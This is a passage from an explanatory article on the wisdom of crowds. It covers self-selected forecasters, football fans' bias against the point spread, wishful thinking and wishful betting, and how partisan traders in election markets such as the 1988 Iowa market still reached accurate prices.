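| Hard, pick 25 | 49% → 54% | 49% → 57% | 46% → 58.5% |
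| Easy again, pick 25 | 69% → 84% | 69% → 74% | 78.5% → 76% |
| Easy again, any number | 69% → 83% | 69% → 76% | 78.5% → 82% |

On the easy questions, the crowd gained much less than its members did, though on the hard ones it gained somewhat more. In the first row, individuals improved by 19 points, but accuracy averaged across questions rose by only 12 and the majority's accuracy by 9.5. Part of the individuals' improvement came from picking easy questions, which people assigned to them would often have got right as well. When people had to pick 25 questions from the easy set, nobody picked seven of the questions in that set, and Bennett and his co-authors scored those seven as coin tosses.

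The evidence that choice helps the crowd is good but not uniform. None of the four comparisons gave strong evidence on majority verdicts alone, but with only 100 questions that measure is less sensitive than averaging over questions. On the averages, the results in the first row were nearly 5,000 times more probable if choice made a difference than if it didn't. That ratio was about 4 for the hard questions and 72 for people who could answer any number, but only 0.6 for the repeat of the first condition, which is no evidence of a benefit. People who could answer any number answered 44 questions on average, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

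Participants also seem to have used private knowledge. They picked 38% of the easy-set questions that they had rated easier than other people did, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. Among people who could not choose their questions, answers from those who had rated a question easy were more accurate than an equal number of answers taken at random.

Choice may also help by making people's errors less alike. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes two experiments, with 947 and 1,198 participants, in which people either chose a decision aid or were randomly assigned one before predicting inflation or playing an estimation game. The crowds that chose their aids were more accurate because different aids produced a spread of errors, not because people chose the best aid.

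The gaps are a bigger problem when a crowd has to cover many questions. Bennett's team faced this in a geopolitical forecasting contest sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. About 600 paid forecasters a week could choose among the open questions, and after seven weeks a quarter of the 111 questions had 54% of the forecasts. Some questions had as few as five forecasters after a full week. Discarding every forecast beyond the 75th on a question removed half the forecasts and barely changed the accuracy, though this calculation covered only 18 questions.

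From the eighth week, the team offered forecasters who wanted a new question only the ten least popular ones. Its combined forecasts had been less accurate than a separate control group's before the change, and were more accurate afterwards. Bennett's test of that reversal gave a ratio of 0.99, so it is unclear whether the change had an effect or the reversal happened by chance. Free choice may help less in forecasting anyway, because forecasters can research a question after picking it and so depend less on what they already know.

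### Football fans and the point spread

Everything so far depends on people feeling sure mainly when they are right. Sports betting offers a case where they don't. Bookmakers often handicap the stronger team, the favourite, with a point spread. *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a basketball game in which the Toronto Raptors are favoured by 10 points over the Orlando Magic. A bet on the Raptors pays only if they win by more than 10. If that spread is fair, both bets are equally good, and raising it to 13 would make the Magic the better bet.

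*Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which fans wagered more than $20,000 over a season of American professional football. The spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, but the crowd still picked favourites more often than underdogs, even when the bettors knew the spreads were skewed. Experience made the bias worse, and Simmons and colleagues suggest the bettors explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced intuitive choices.

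The fans knew enough to do better. When they estimated the difference in points between the two teams, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. An organiser could have compared those estimates with the spread and bet on the underdogs.

A theory that Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson proposed in 2006 explains the difference. Someone betting against a spread first answers the easier question of who will win the game. The favourite comes to mind quickly and feels certain, and the bettor carries that certainty over to the harder question of whether the favourite will beat the spread, where it is a poor guide. People in their studies even picked favourites against spreads they had set themselves when they were confident about who would win.

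Walker and colleagues tested part of this theory with 248 people and 44 past basketball games between unnamed teams. Participants picked the favourite against the spread 64% of the time, which was not foolish in itself, since favourites happened to beat the spread in 59% of these games. But participants were no more likely to back the favourite in the games where it beat the spread (the correlation was −0.13, indistinguishable from zero). The faster people named the likely winner of a game, the more of them backed the favourite against the spread. More of them also backed the favourite when they were more confident about the winner, once the size of the spread is held constant (the published correlations imply a correlation of about 0.67). The raw correlation was only 0.19 because games with confident predictions also had larger spreads, which put people off backing the favourite.

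Point spreads are accurate, but bettors may not be the reason. Levitt (2002) examined a season of football betting records and found that bookmakers predicted games better than their customers and set spreads to exploit the customers' biases.

Simmons and colleagues studied how fans pick a side, not whether fans should choose their games, so their experiment does not contradict Bennett's. It shows that a crowd can be confident for reasons unrelated to the right answer. Letting such confidence decide who answers could make the crowd much less accurate. If the 200 people in the opening example were sure of the wrong answer and the other 800 still guessed, 40% of the full crowd would be right. If only half of the 200 and a tenth of the guessers volunteered, 40 of the 180 volunteers would be right, or 22%. Bennett also expects a self-directed crowd to do worse than an assigned one on questions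 where more confident people are less accurate, though he thinks such questions are rare.

### Choosing the crowd by its record

An organiser who doesn't trust people's confidence can select them by past accuracy instead. But past success is partly luck, so the single best performer may not stay the best. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, cite the economist Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005. His forecasts of economic growth and inflation for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd.

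Mannes and colleagues recommend ranking judges by their record and averaging the top few. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. The average of the top three to six judges consistently beat the best-ranked judge and did at least as well as the average of everyone. The version they published in 2014, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, recommends five judges.

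The formula for correlated errors shows why so few judges are enough. If errors have a correlation of 0.2 and no common bias, averaging 50 judges cuts the error variance to 0.216 of a single judge's, and averaging five cuts it to 0.36. Five selected judges are therefore more accurate than all 50 if their individual error variance is less than 60% of the average judge's. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold rises to 85%, because leaving out most of the judges loses less accuracy when they share more of their errors.

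Records are harder to compare when people choose their own questions, because someone who answers only easy ones will look skilled. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) proposed a measure that largely avoids this problem. It scores the crowd's average forecast for each event on a scale of 0 to 100, scores it again without a given person, and averages the differences over all the events that person forecast.

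Suppose four people give an event a 40% chance, a fifth gives it 90%, and it happens. The crowd's average is 50%, which scores 75. Without the fifth person the average would be 40%, which scores 64, so that person contributed 11 points. Each of the others contributed about −2.4. If all five had said 90%, everyone would have scored very well on that event but contributed zero.

Budescu and Chen applied the measure to 1,233 volunteers on a public forecasting site, who chose which events to forecast and answered about ten each. They kept only people with a positive contribution and weighted them by its size. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than an unweighted average or one weighted by each person's past scores. The method also worked on professional forecasts collected by the European Central Bank.

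The most thorough comparison comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in an earlier IARPA tournament from 2011 to 2015. Each season it invited the top 2% of its forecasters to join an elite group. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared elite and ordinary crowds on the 136 questions of the final season. Some forecasters traded in a play-money market. Others worked in teams and stated probabilities, which the researchers combined with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records. The table shows Brier scores, which measure squared error from 0 (perfect) to 2. Always forecasting 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

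| System | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |
| Team polls | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |

Using a market rather than a poll made no statistically significant difference. Even a plain average of two elite teams (24 to 28 people) scored 0.176, compared with 0.228 for a plain average of the whole ordinary crowd in the polls. The elite forecasters' advantage came from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, since both crowds' stated probabilities matched actual frequencies about equally well. The advantage was small relative to the spread of scores across questions, about 0.15 standard deviations, because questions differ so much in difficulty.

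Selection may not account for all of that advantage. The project invited elite forecasters to workshops and put those in the polls on teams with one another, while 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that season. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of selection, experience and contact with other elite forecasters. That is still the relevant figure for an organiser who can offer the same combination.

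### Telling knowledge from false confidence

Letting people choose which questions to answer improves the result when they choose the ones they know about, but harms it when they choose out of misplaced certainty or because they want a particular outcome. Credentials are a poor guide to which of these is happening. Atanasov and colleagues note that education, professional experience and eminence have surprisingly little relation to forecasting accuracy.

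Bennett tried a more direct test by adding six questions with no correct answer to a quiz of 94 ordinary ones. People who knew the limits of their knowledge could skip them. The number of these six questions a person skipped predicted their value to the crowd better than their accuracy on the ordinary questions did, and a small crowd selected this way was highly accurate. The test works only because the organiser knows in advance which questions should be skipped, and Bennett could confirm its value only by checking the other answers against a key.

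Even with scored outcomes, skill takes a long time to show. Among the Good Judgment Project's ordinary forecasters, the correlation between rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets, where one lucky bet can make a trader's year. (Researchers have looked for a skilled minority in the records of Polymarket, a real-money betting site, too.)

Without scored outcomes, the organiser can't tell from the replies whether letting people choose their questions helped. In both examples, the organiser received 180 replies, split 140 to 40. The majority was right in the example where 200 people knew the answer, and wrong in the example where 200 people were sure of the wrong one.

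## Do people bet on what they hope will happen?

A football fan who bets $50 on her own team may overrate its chances because she wants it to win, which is called desirability bias or wishful thinking. Or she may judge the odds correctly and still bet more on her team because she wants it to win, which is called wishful betting. The bet is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the betting records alone which bias caused it. Better information may correct a fan's mistaken belief about the odds, but it won't make her willing to profit from her team's defeat.

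### What voters expect

Most people expect the candidate they support to win. Before American presidential elections, University of Michigan surveys have asked people how they intend to vote and who they think will win. *Wishes, expectations and actions* (Forsythe, Rietz and Ross, 1999) gives results from 1952 to 1996, including early ones collected by Granberg and Brent. Across the twelve elections, between 71% and 84% of respondents expected their preferred candidate to win. In 1980, 87.0% of Jimmy Carter's voters expected Carter to win, and 80.4% of Ronald Reagan's voters expected Reagan to win.

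| Election (Democrat–Republican) | Democratic voters who expected the Democrat to win | Republican voters who expected the Republican to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1964: Johnson–Goldwater | 98.6% | 30.5% |
| 1980: Carter–Reagan | 87.0% | 80.4% |
| 1984: Mondale–Reagan | 28.8% | 99.0% |
| 1992: Clinton–Bush | 87.5% | 69.0% |
| 1996: Clinton–Dole | 99.1% | 25.6% |

Voters took the evidence into account. Most supporters of Goldwater, Mondale and Dole, who all lost badly, expected their candidate to lose. But more than a quarter expected him to win, which almost nobody on the other side thought possible.

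These surveys don't prove that the wish caused the expectation, because at least three other explanations fit. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A Carter voter whose friends and colleagues nearly all backed Carter could make that mistake without any wishful thinking. Voters may also have seen different news, and favourable stories about a candidate can make a person both like the candidate and rate the candidate's chances highly. Finally, the expectation may have caused the wish, if some people support whoever seems likely to win.

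### Cards that people wanted to draw

An experimenter can rule out these explanations by controlling which outcome people have reason to want. In 1953 Francis Irwin did this with packs of cards. Students knew what proportion of each pack was marked, and that drawing a marked card would either win or lose them a point. Before each draw they said whether they expected a marked card. They expected one 61% of the time when it would win a point and 48% when it would lose one. An earlier version with children produced a much larger gap. When only a tenth of the cards were marked, almost half the children expected to draw a marked card if it would win, and none did if it would lose them a point.

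The psychologist Julian Rotter objected that these participants had no reason to separate their expectations from their wishes, since a wrong answer carried no penalty. Later experimenters therefore paid for accuracy or stressed its importance, but the effect persisted. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, combined 12 samples of adults and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. At that ratio, if half of a group would predict an unwanted card, about 69% would predict a wanted one.

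The bias disappeared when people had to state a probability instead of naming an outcome. In 1995 Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu asked people how likely a random draw was to produce a colour that would win them money. In four experiments people did not tend to overrate that colour's chances, and in two of these they tended to underrate them slightly. Across the nine samples that Krizan and Windschitl could combine, wanting an outcome raised its estimated probability by 0.01 standard deviations, or practically nothing.

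*The Desirability Bias In Predictions* (2010) proposes an explanation called biased guessing and supports it with five experiments. People often judge the chances realistically, but when they have to name one outcome and have no good reason to choose either, they guess the one they want. The bias in a crowd's combined answer can therefore depend on whether the organiser averages probabilities or counts votes. Suppose a hundred people all know that half the cards in a pack are red, and all want the next card to be red. The average of their stated probabilities would be 50%, which is correct, but their vote on the next card could be unanimous for red.

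When people guess cards with known odds, they can simply repeat the proportion they were told, which leaves little room for bias in their probabilities. Experiments on events without stated odds have mixed results. In one, people arbitrarily assigned to one of two darts teams rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In another, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances in easy trivia categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, so there was no bias overall. Across five such experiments, the average effect was small, at 0.20 standard deviations. Krizan and Windschitl concluded that the evidence for the bias was much thinner than the popularity of the idea suggested.

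### Fans who had strong wishes

A prize of a few dollars may produce too weak a wish to test. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, therefore studied people who already cared a great deal about who won. They followed 386 fans of American professional football through the 17 weeks of the 2008 season and asked them to predict every Sunday and Monday game. Each week, a fan could earn up to $3.50, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in the predicted margins, and the best forecaster won $50.

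The fans' favourite teams won exactly half their games on average, but in every week fans picked them to win at least 60% of the time. The bias was as strong after four months of results as after four weeks. Fans' predictions for their own team did track its wins and losses more closely as the season went on. They got better at telling the team's easy games from its hard ones but remained too hopeful about both.

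Massey and colleagues ran four tests of whether desire was the cause. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite, and still 16 points more likely after adjustment for the team's strength and how much the fan knew about it. Across all teams, the more a fan liked a team, the more often the fan picked it. Fans also picked their favourite more often in weeks when they said they wanted the win more. The bias was largest in close games, where the evidence is least decisive and hope can have the most influence. When the bookmakers' spread implied an even chance, fans picked their own team about 70% of the time.

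The week-to-week test is the most persuasive, because a fan's general knowledge of the team can't easily explain why the bias rises and falls with the fan's wishes. But the result for close games also fits biased guessing, since fans could pick their own team in 70% of even games without believing it has a 70% chance of winning.

When the psychologists Bradley Love, Łukasz Kopeć and Olivia Guest asked football fans how many games their teams would win, the average answer was 9.6. Over the whole league that makes 307 wins, 51 more than the schedule allowed, according to Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion*. Fans' optimism about different teams does not cancel out here, because each team's forecast comes only from its own fans.

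Fans could also be picking their own team out of loyalty, without believing it will win. Simmons and Massey tested this in *Is Optimism Real?* (2012) by offering 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Among fans whose favourite team was playing, 81.0% of those offered $5 picked it, compared with 75.7% of those offered $50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these fans supported the stronger team and had good reason to pick it, so comparing them with neutral fans predicting the same games is more informative. Even with $50 at stake, fans of the weaker team were much less likely than neutral fans to pick the stronger one.

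Simmons and Massey then looked only at the 313 participants who seemed to believe their predictions. These people gave their pick a better than even chance of winning, expected to be more surprised by a loss than a win, said they genuinely believed it would win, and gave the highest rating for their motivation to be accurate. The bias was somewhat weaker in this group but still large. This is good evidence that some fans believe their hopeful forecasts, though it relies on what they reported about themselves.

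### Refusing to bet against one's own side

When fans are paid for accurate predictions, picking the opposing team becomes a bet against their own, and many refuse to make it. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2016), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, offered college sports fans a free bet that would pay $5 in real money if their team lost. More than 45% turned it down.

Optimism can't explain those refusals. The bet cost nothing, so even a fan who was certain of victory had nothing to lose by accepting it, and one who feared defeat could have had $5 as consolation. Morewedge and colleagues attribute the refusals to identity, because fans would see taking the money as a sign that they were less loyal than they wanted to be. They found the same reluctance among supporters of presidential candidates. According to *Most people won’t bet against favorite candidates, teams* (The Journalist's Resource),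 they found no evidence that superstition or a moral objection to profiting from suffering was responsible. Fans were willing to bet on outcomes that would make the other team's supporters miserable, and describing the bet against their own team as insurance did not persuade them to take it.

If so many fans refuse free money, some who picked their own team for $50 may not have believed it would win. Separating belief from loyalty requires measuring both beliefs and bets. Donkor, Götte and colleagues did this with English Premier League football in *The Price of Identity* (2023). About 800 participants in Kenya and 1,600 in Britain placed nearly 40,000 bets from a budget the researchers gave them (SIEPR, *What soccer fans can teach us about the rationale*). Fans overestimated their own team's chances by 10–18%, even when they saw professional bookmakers' forecasts, and bet 20% more of their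 budget on that team than on neutral teams.

Donkor and colleagues then split that extra 20% into two parts, using a model of how people divide a budget among bets. Mistaken beliefs accounted for 30–44% of it, and reluctance to bet against their own team accounted for the other 56–70%. Fans behaved as if money won when their team lost were worth 17–27% less than other money, so they treated a $10 win as if it were about $8. The exact split depends on the model, but both parts are substantial.

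### How accurate traders produced a biased market

Wishful betting can distort a market's forecast even if the bettors' beliefs start out sound. People in a market learn from one another's trades, so biased bets can lead to biased beliefs. Seybert and Bloomfield (2009) demonstrated this in two experiments in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*.

The first had 32 students who had all taken part in experimental markets before. They traded in eight groups of four. Each security was worth $50 in laboratory money plus two random numbers, each between −25 and +25. Two members of each group knew one number and the other two knew the other, so the group had enough information to work out the exact value, but no individual did. Trading began at $50 and lasted 60 seconds. A computerised dealer raised the price by $1 whenever someone bought a share and lowered it by $1 whenever someone sold.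 When trading ended, each participant estimated the value before the computer revealed it.

Seybert and Bloomfield gave all four traders a reason to hope for the same outcome. For eight of the securities they analysed, everyone received a bonus if the value turned out to be above $50 and paid a penalty if it was below. For another eight, the payments were reversed. The traders knew that nobody could influence the value. A cautious trader who would collect a bonus for a high value should insure against a low one by selling shares, which would push the price down.

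When all the traders wanted a high value, the closing price averaged $3.38 above the true value, and when they all wanted a low one, it averaged $0.83 below. The traders' own estimates were $3.26 too high in the first case and $0.37 too low in the second. The market did not restrain the traders with more wishful estimates, who traded more and lost more money.

An example shows how this can happen even if everyone starts with accurate beliefs:

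1. One pair of traders knows that its number is +10 and the other pair knows that its number is −10, so the security is worth $50. If both pairs traded only on what they knew, one might buy ten shares and the other sell ten, and the price would stay at $50.
2. Everyone wants a high value, so each pair leans three shares in that direction. One pair buys 13 shares, the other sells only seven, and the price rises to $56.
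3. Both pairs treat the price as information. The pair with +10 expected $60 on its own number alone, and concludes from $56 that the other number must be −4. The pair with −10 expected $40, and concludes that the other number must be +16.
4. Both pairs now estimate the value at $56. Neither misread its own number, but both mistook the other pair's hopes for knowledge.

To avoid the error, traders would have to subtract the effect of all six hopeful shares from the price, but a hopeful purchase looks the same on the screen as an informed one.

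The results fit this account, since traders' estimates were much more alike within groups than between them. If each trader had engaged in wishful thinking independently, the groups should not have differed so much. But there were only eight groups. Prices were higher when traders wished for a high value in only five of them, and estimates were higher in six. Two groups had price gaps of $13 and $14, while the other six averaged about $1. When each group is treated as one observation, the average gaps in price and estimates are both slightly less than twice their standard errors, so this experiment is suggestive at best. Seybert and Bloomfield also didn't ask for estimates before trading, so they could not show directly that beliefs had started out accurate.

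### Watching bets or hearing beliefs

Their second experiment used a version of Irwin's card game. Seventy-four business students bet on draws from 12 decks, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the cards were red. For each deck, one colour carried a 50-cent bonus. Participants could also stake up to 50 cents on either colour, and they estimated the chance of drawing red. The bonus colours were balanced across the decks, so an unbiased bettor would have staked as much overall on the bonus colours as on the others.

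A control group of 22 learned roughly what percentage of each deck's cards were red, for example between 40% and 60%. The other participants learned instead how many people in the control group had bet on each colour, what the control group believed on average, or both.

| What participants learned | Share of stakes on the wanted colour | Average error in beliefs, toward the wanted colour |
|---|---|---|
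| Range of red cards (control group) | 69% | −0.7 points |
| Control group's beliefs | 56.4% | −0.5 points |
| Control group's bets and beliefs | 67.8% | +0.2 points |
| Control group's bets only | 83.5% | +5.5 points |

The control group bet wishfully but had accurate beliefs. People who saw only those bets came to believe that the wanted colour was more likely than it was, and then bet on it even more heavily than the control group. All 18 of them staked more on wanted colours than on unwanted ones. People who also learned what the control group believed had accurate beliefs but still bet wishfully.

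This is stronger evidence than the market experiment, because information flowed in only one direction and Seybert and Bloomfield measured beliefs at each stage. But the observers had bonuses of their own, and a count of bets is vaguer than a stated probability, so some observers may have interpreted the count in the way that suited them. Showing the same bets to people with no bonus would reveal how much of the error came from the bets alone.

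### Why shared wishes matter more than strong ones

Wishful bets move a price only to the extent that they fail to cancel. Suppose all traders bet equal amounts and each leans toward the wanted outcome with the same strength. The average push on the price is then

strength of the wish × (share who want a high price − share who want a low price)

Traders' wishes cancel out if the traders split evenly, however strong the wishes are, but even a mild wish has its full effect on the price if all of them want it high. A crowd split 55 to 45 would need wishes ten times as strong as a unanimous crowd's to move the price as far. In the earlier formula for a crowd's error, a wish that traders have in common adds to the shared bias.

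Forsythe and colleagues found a similar effect in a laboratory market with ten traders. The traders exchanged blue and green certificates, and at the end of each period one colour paid out, with a 30% chance for blue and 70% for green. In some periods all ten would also win $2 if a particular colour paid out, regardless of how they had traded. In nine of ten cases, the price of the certificate tied to the prize rose compared with the preceding period without a prize. But both certificates were generally overpriced, and its share of their combined price rose in only six cases, which is modest support from a single session.

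Seybert and Bloomfield argue that election markets are relatively safe from wishful betting because supporters of the two sides offset each other, as they believe happened among the partisan traders in an Iowa market on the 1988 presidential race. They consider financial markets more vulnerable, since nearly everyone wants the economy to grow, along with markets inside companies, such as one in which Hewlett-Packard employees forecast the firm's sales. Their inference is reasonable, but neither of their experiments included a market in which traders had opposing wishes, so they did not test whether those wishes cancel out.

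In an election market, the effect of wishful betting depends on the balance of support among traders, which may be quite different from the balance among voters. If 80% of traders support one candidate, the net push toward that candidate is 60% as large as it would be if they all did, even if the country is evenly divided.

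## How can a market price be right when most bettors are partisan?

In the first Iowa election market, in 1988, nine in ten surveyed traders supported George Bush or Michael Dukakis, and they tended to buy shares in their own candidate. The closing prices still implied a winning margin within a point of the real one. The partisans' errors may have cancelled out, or a few unbiased traders may have corrected them. In other markets, errors would cancel out only if the crowd were balanced, but a well-funded unbiased minority could in principle correct even a crowd that leans heavily to one side.

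### How offers become a price

An election contract pays a sum that depends on the result. An all-or-nothing contract might pay $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so people often read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance of winning. A vote-share contract pays in proportion to the candidate's share of the vote. The 1988 Iowa contracts paid $2.50 times that share, so a Bush contract bought for $1.25 would make a profit if Bush got more than half the vote. Dividing the price by $2.50 gives the implied vote share.

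The organisers sold shares in sets for $2.50, with one share each in Bush, Dukakis, Jesse Jackson and the rest of the field. The vote shares had to add up to 100%, so a full set always paid back $2.50. A trader who thought Bush was overpriced could buy a set and sell the Bush share. The organisers took no cut, so one trader's gain was another's loss.

Traders then made offers to one another. Suppose the best standing offer to buy Bush stock is $1.31 and the best offer to sell is $1.34. Someone who wants a share at once can accept the $1.34 offer, while a more patient buyer can post an offer of $1.32 and wait for a seller. Standing offers are called limit orders, and immediate acceptances market orders. Every trade happens at a price set in a limit order, so people who post offers close to the current price influence it most directly.

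### The Iowa market of 1988

Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, describe the market they ran from June until the morning after the election. For legal reasons, they admitted only members of the University of Iowa. The 192 traders invested between $5 and $420 each, for a total of $4,967. Students were the largest group, 71% of the traders were men, and more than 90% were white. Among those who planned to vote, 50% preferred Bush and 41% Dukakis, close to the national figures of 46% and 40%.

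On the eve of the election, prices implied 53.2% of the vote for Bush and 45.2% for Dukakis. Bush won by 53.2% to 45.4%. As a share of the two-candidate vote, the predicted lead was 8.13 points and the actual lead was 7.87. The last polls from six major organisations showed leads of 4.17 to 11.58 points, and the closest was off by 1.2 points. Those polls were a few days older than the closing prices, but the prices from 2 to 5 November implied an average lead of 7.03 points, still closer than any of the polls.

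The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected in 2008 that such comparisons are unfair to polls. A price is a forecast for election day, while a poll measures how people would vote now, and early leads tend to shrink. When they discounted the leads accordingly, poll-based forecasts beat the Iowa vote-share prices over the elections from 1988 to 2004. In the summer of 1988, Bush went from 17 points behind in the average poll to 5 ahead within about three weeks, while the Iowa prices hardly moved. That stability isn't good evidence of the traders' judgment, because most of them had left campus and those who remained exchanged only 15 shares in the first three weeks of August. The Iowa record shows that partisan traders can arrive at an accurate price, but not that they knew more than a careful reader of the polls.

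### Partisans with money at stake

Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues also surveyed their traders and matched the answers to their trades. They wrote that 80.4% of Dukakis supporters thought Dukakis did better than Bush in the third debate. But in the fuller table that Forsythe, Rietz and Ross published in 1999, only 41.3% said Dukakis had won, and another 39.1% called it a draw or had no opinion. Together, these groups make up the 80.4% of Dukakis supporters who didn't say Bush had won, compared with 21.8% of Bush supporters. Still, the traders' judgments depended partly on what they saw. After the vice-presidential debate, 51% of Bush supporters said Dukakis's running mate had won, as did 94% of Dukakis supporters.

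Traders backed these opinions with money. After the first debate, those who thought Bush had won raised Bush's portion of their shares in the two candidates by 4.8 percentage points, and those who thought Dukakis had won cut it by 4.0. On a typical active day, 62% of the Bush supporters trading Bush stock bought more of it than they sold, compared with 31% of the Dukakis supporters. In Dukakis stock, the figures were 39% for Bush supporters and 68% for Dukakis supporters.

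Canadian traders behaved similarly in a 1993 market at the University of British Columbia. Each contract paid $1 times a party's share of seats in the House of Commons. At the close, supporters of the New Democratic Party had 17.4% of their net holdings in that party's contracts, compared with 4.9% for all traders. The figures were 31.5% and 9.7% for the Progressive Conservatives, and 35.8% and 16.7% for the Reform Party. After the English-language leaders' debate, 83% of Reform supporters thought their leader had won, compared with 39% of Liberals and 14% of New Democrats who thought the Reform leader had won.

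Forsythe and colleagues report an average error of 0.53 percentage points for the Canadian election. This presumably refers to a companion market on vote shares, since the seat prices were much further off. They implied about 10% of the seats for the Progressive Conservatives and about 50% for the Liberals, but the Progressive Conservatives won two of 295 seats and the Liberals won 60%. Partisan buying doesn't obviously explain these errors, because the Liberals had the most supporters among the surveyed traders and their contracts were underpriced. The errors more likely arose because it is hard to predict how votes will convert into seats. The Progressive Conservatives won 16% of the vote but almost no districts.

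### Twenty-two traders near the price

Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues considered three explanations for the accuracy of the 1988 market. They rejected luck because only one of the seven election markets they had run since had done badly, and it had attracted little trading. They rejected the idea that partisan biases cancelled out because the traders did not lean toward Bush as the voters did. By election day, Bush supporters made up 46.7% of the traders and held 49.7% of the money, though Bush won by eight points.

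Traders' biases can cancel even if the traders don't resemble the electorate, so the argument against cancellation is weak. Suppose the evidence points to a Bush lead of eight points, but Bush supporters read it as 12 and Dukakis supporters read it as four. If each side has half the money, as was nearly true in Iowa, the average estimate is eight.

They preferred a third explanation, the marginal-trader hypothesis. They argued that surveys of bias describe the average trader, but prices depend on marginal traders, whose offers are close to the current price. If these traders are unbiased, they can keep the price accurate by buying Dukakis stock cheaply from Bush supporters and selling it for more to Dukakis supporters.

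They looked for such people in the three weeks from 18 October to 7 November. A trader counted as marginal if, on at least three days, he or she had a limit order standing within two cents of the day's last price, or one that somebody else accepted. Twenty-two traders qualified and 170 did not. (They excluded one man who had sold all his Bush and Dukakis stock to buy worthless Jackson shares and "send a message to Jesse".) All 22 were men, compared with 68% of the others. They had invested an average of $56 each, compared with $21 for the others, and their median return was 9.6%, compared with zero.

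The table shows how much each group favoured its own side, measured by the difference between the two camps' net purchases on an average active day. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Traders | Bush stock: extra shares bought by Bush supporters | Dukakis stock: extra shares bought by Dukakis supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 22 marginal traders | 0.59 (2.27) | 2.47 (2.32) |
| 170 others | 2.67 (0.84) | 2.95 (0.84) |

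Among the 170, each camp clearly favoured its own candidate. Among the 22, neither difference was statistically significant, and Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues concluded that these traders showed no partisan bias. But their difference in Dukakis stock was nearly as large as everyone else's, and it was not significant because the group was so small and its trading so erratic. The figures are compatible with the 22 having no bias or as much as the others.

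The marginal traders' returns are also less impressive than they look. Their median return over the last three weeks was 11.6% at an annual rate, or about 40 cents on $56. A trader can earn that much without any political insight by offering to buy slightly below the market price and to sell slightly above it, then waiting for impatient people to accept both offers.

The researchers also report that on 52 of 64 days without major news, marginal traders sold Bush stock when its price rose or bought it when it fell. They took this as a sign that these traders could tell real news from noise. But anyone with standing limit orders on both sides will show the same pattern, because a rising price triggers the sell orders and a falling price triggers the buy orders.

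The researchers chose the definition after the market had closed, but small changes to it, such as requiring two days or five instead of three, gave much the same results. The reason for choosing those three weeks is less clear. The 1992 article says prices moved most after the second presidential debate, while the 1999 survey says the period was chosen because prices were very stable. No version of the definition could show what the price would have been without the 22 traders.

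### Do informed traders set the price?

Gruca and Berg (2007), in *Public Information Bias and Prediction Market Accuracy*, raise two theoretical objections to the marginal trader hypothesis. The first is that marginal traders would need to know how biased the other traders were and how many belonged to each camp, which Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues themselves thought implausible. This seems answerable, because a trader who expects Bush to get 53% can buy below $1.33 and sell above it without knowing anything about the other traders. The second, which is harder to answer, is that traders can exploit other people's mistakes without knowing the outcome, so the hypothesis doesn't explain how marginal traders know the right price.

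Gruca and Berg suggest that traders correct known errors in public information. In American state and local races, for example, most undecided voters choose the challenger, so polls understate challengers' support. In seven Iowa markets on 1994 races, prices were more accurate than the polls. This explanation doesn't require traders to have private information, and it fits Erikson and Wlezien's finding that adjusted polls do very well.

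There is better evidence that traders who set prices are more careful. Oliven and Rietz (2004), in *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made*, studied the 1992 presidential market in Iowa, which had 1,102 traders. A Bush contract and a Clinton contract together always paid $1, and the organisers would buy back a pair for that sum at any time. Suppose a trader can sell a Bush contract for 50 cents while somebody is offering a Clinton contract for 40. Whatever the trader believes about the election, buying the Clinton contract and returning the pair would leave them with 60 cents, 10 cents more than selling the Bush contract.

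Traders made mistakes of this kind in 34.4% of the orders that accepted someone else's price, but in only 5.8% of the orders that set a new best price. Traders chose for themselves whether to accept or set prices, and the more experienced and better educated set them more often. Self-selection therefore gave careful people a disproportionate influence on the price. But these mistakes came from carelessness, so avoiding them doesn't show that a trader was free of partisan bias.

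In *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022) looked for informed traders in a market on world events that ran for a year and a half and paid about £70,000 in rewards. An automated dealer changed the price after every trade, so the researchers could see the price at which each person stopped buying or selling, a rough estimate of that person's belief. They classed traders as price-sensitive if those traders tended to push the price back after others had moved it away from that level.

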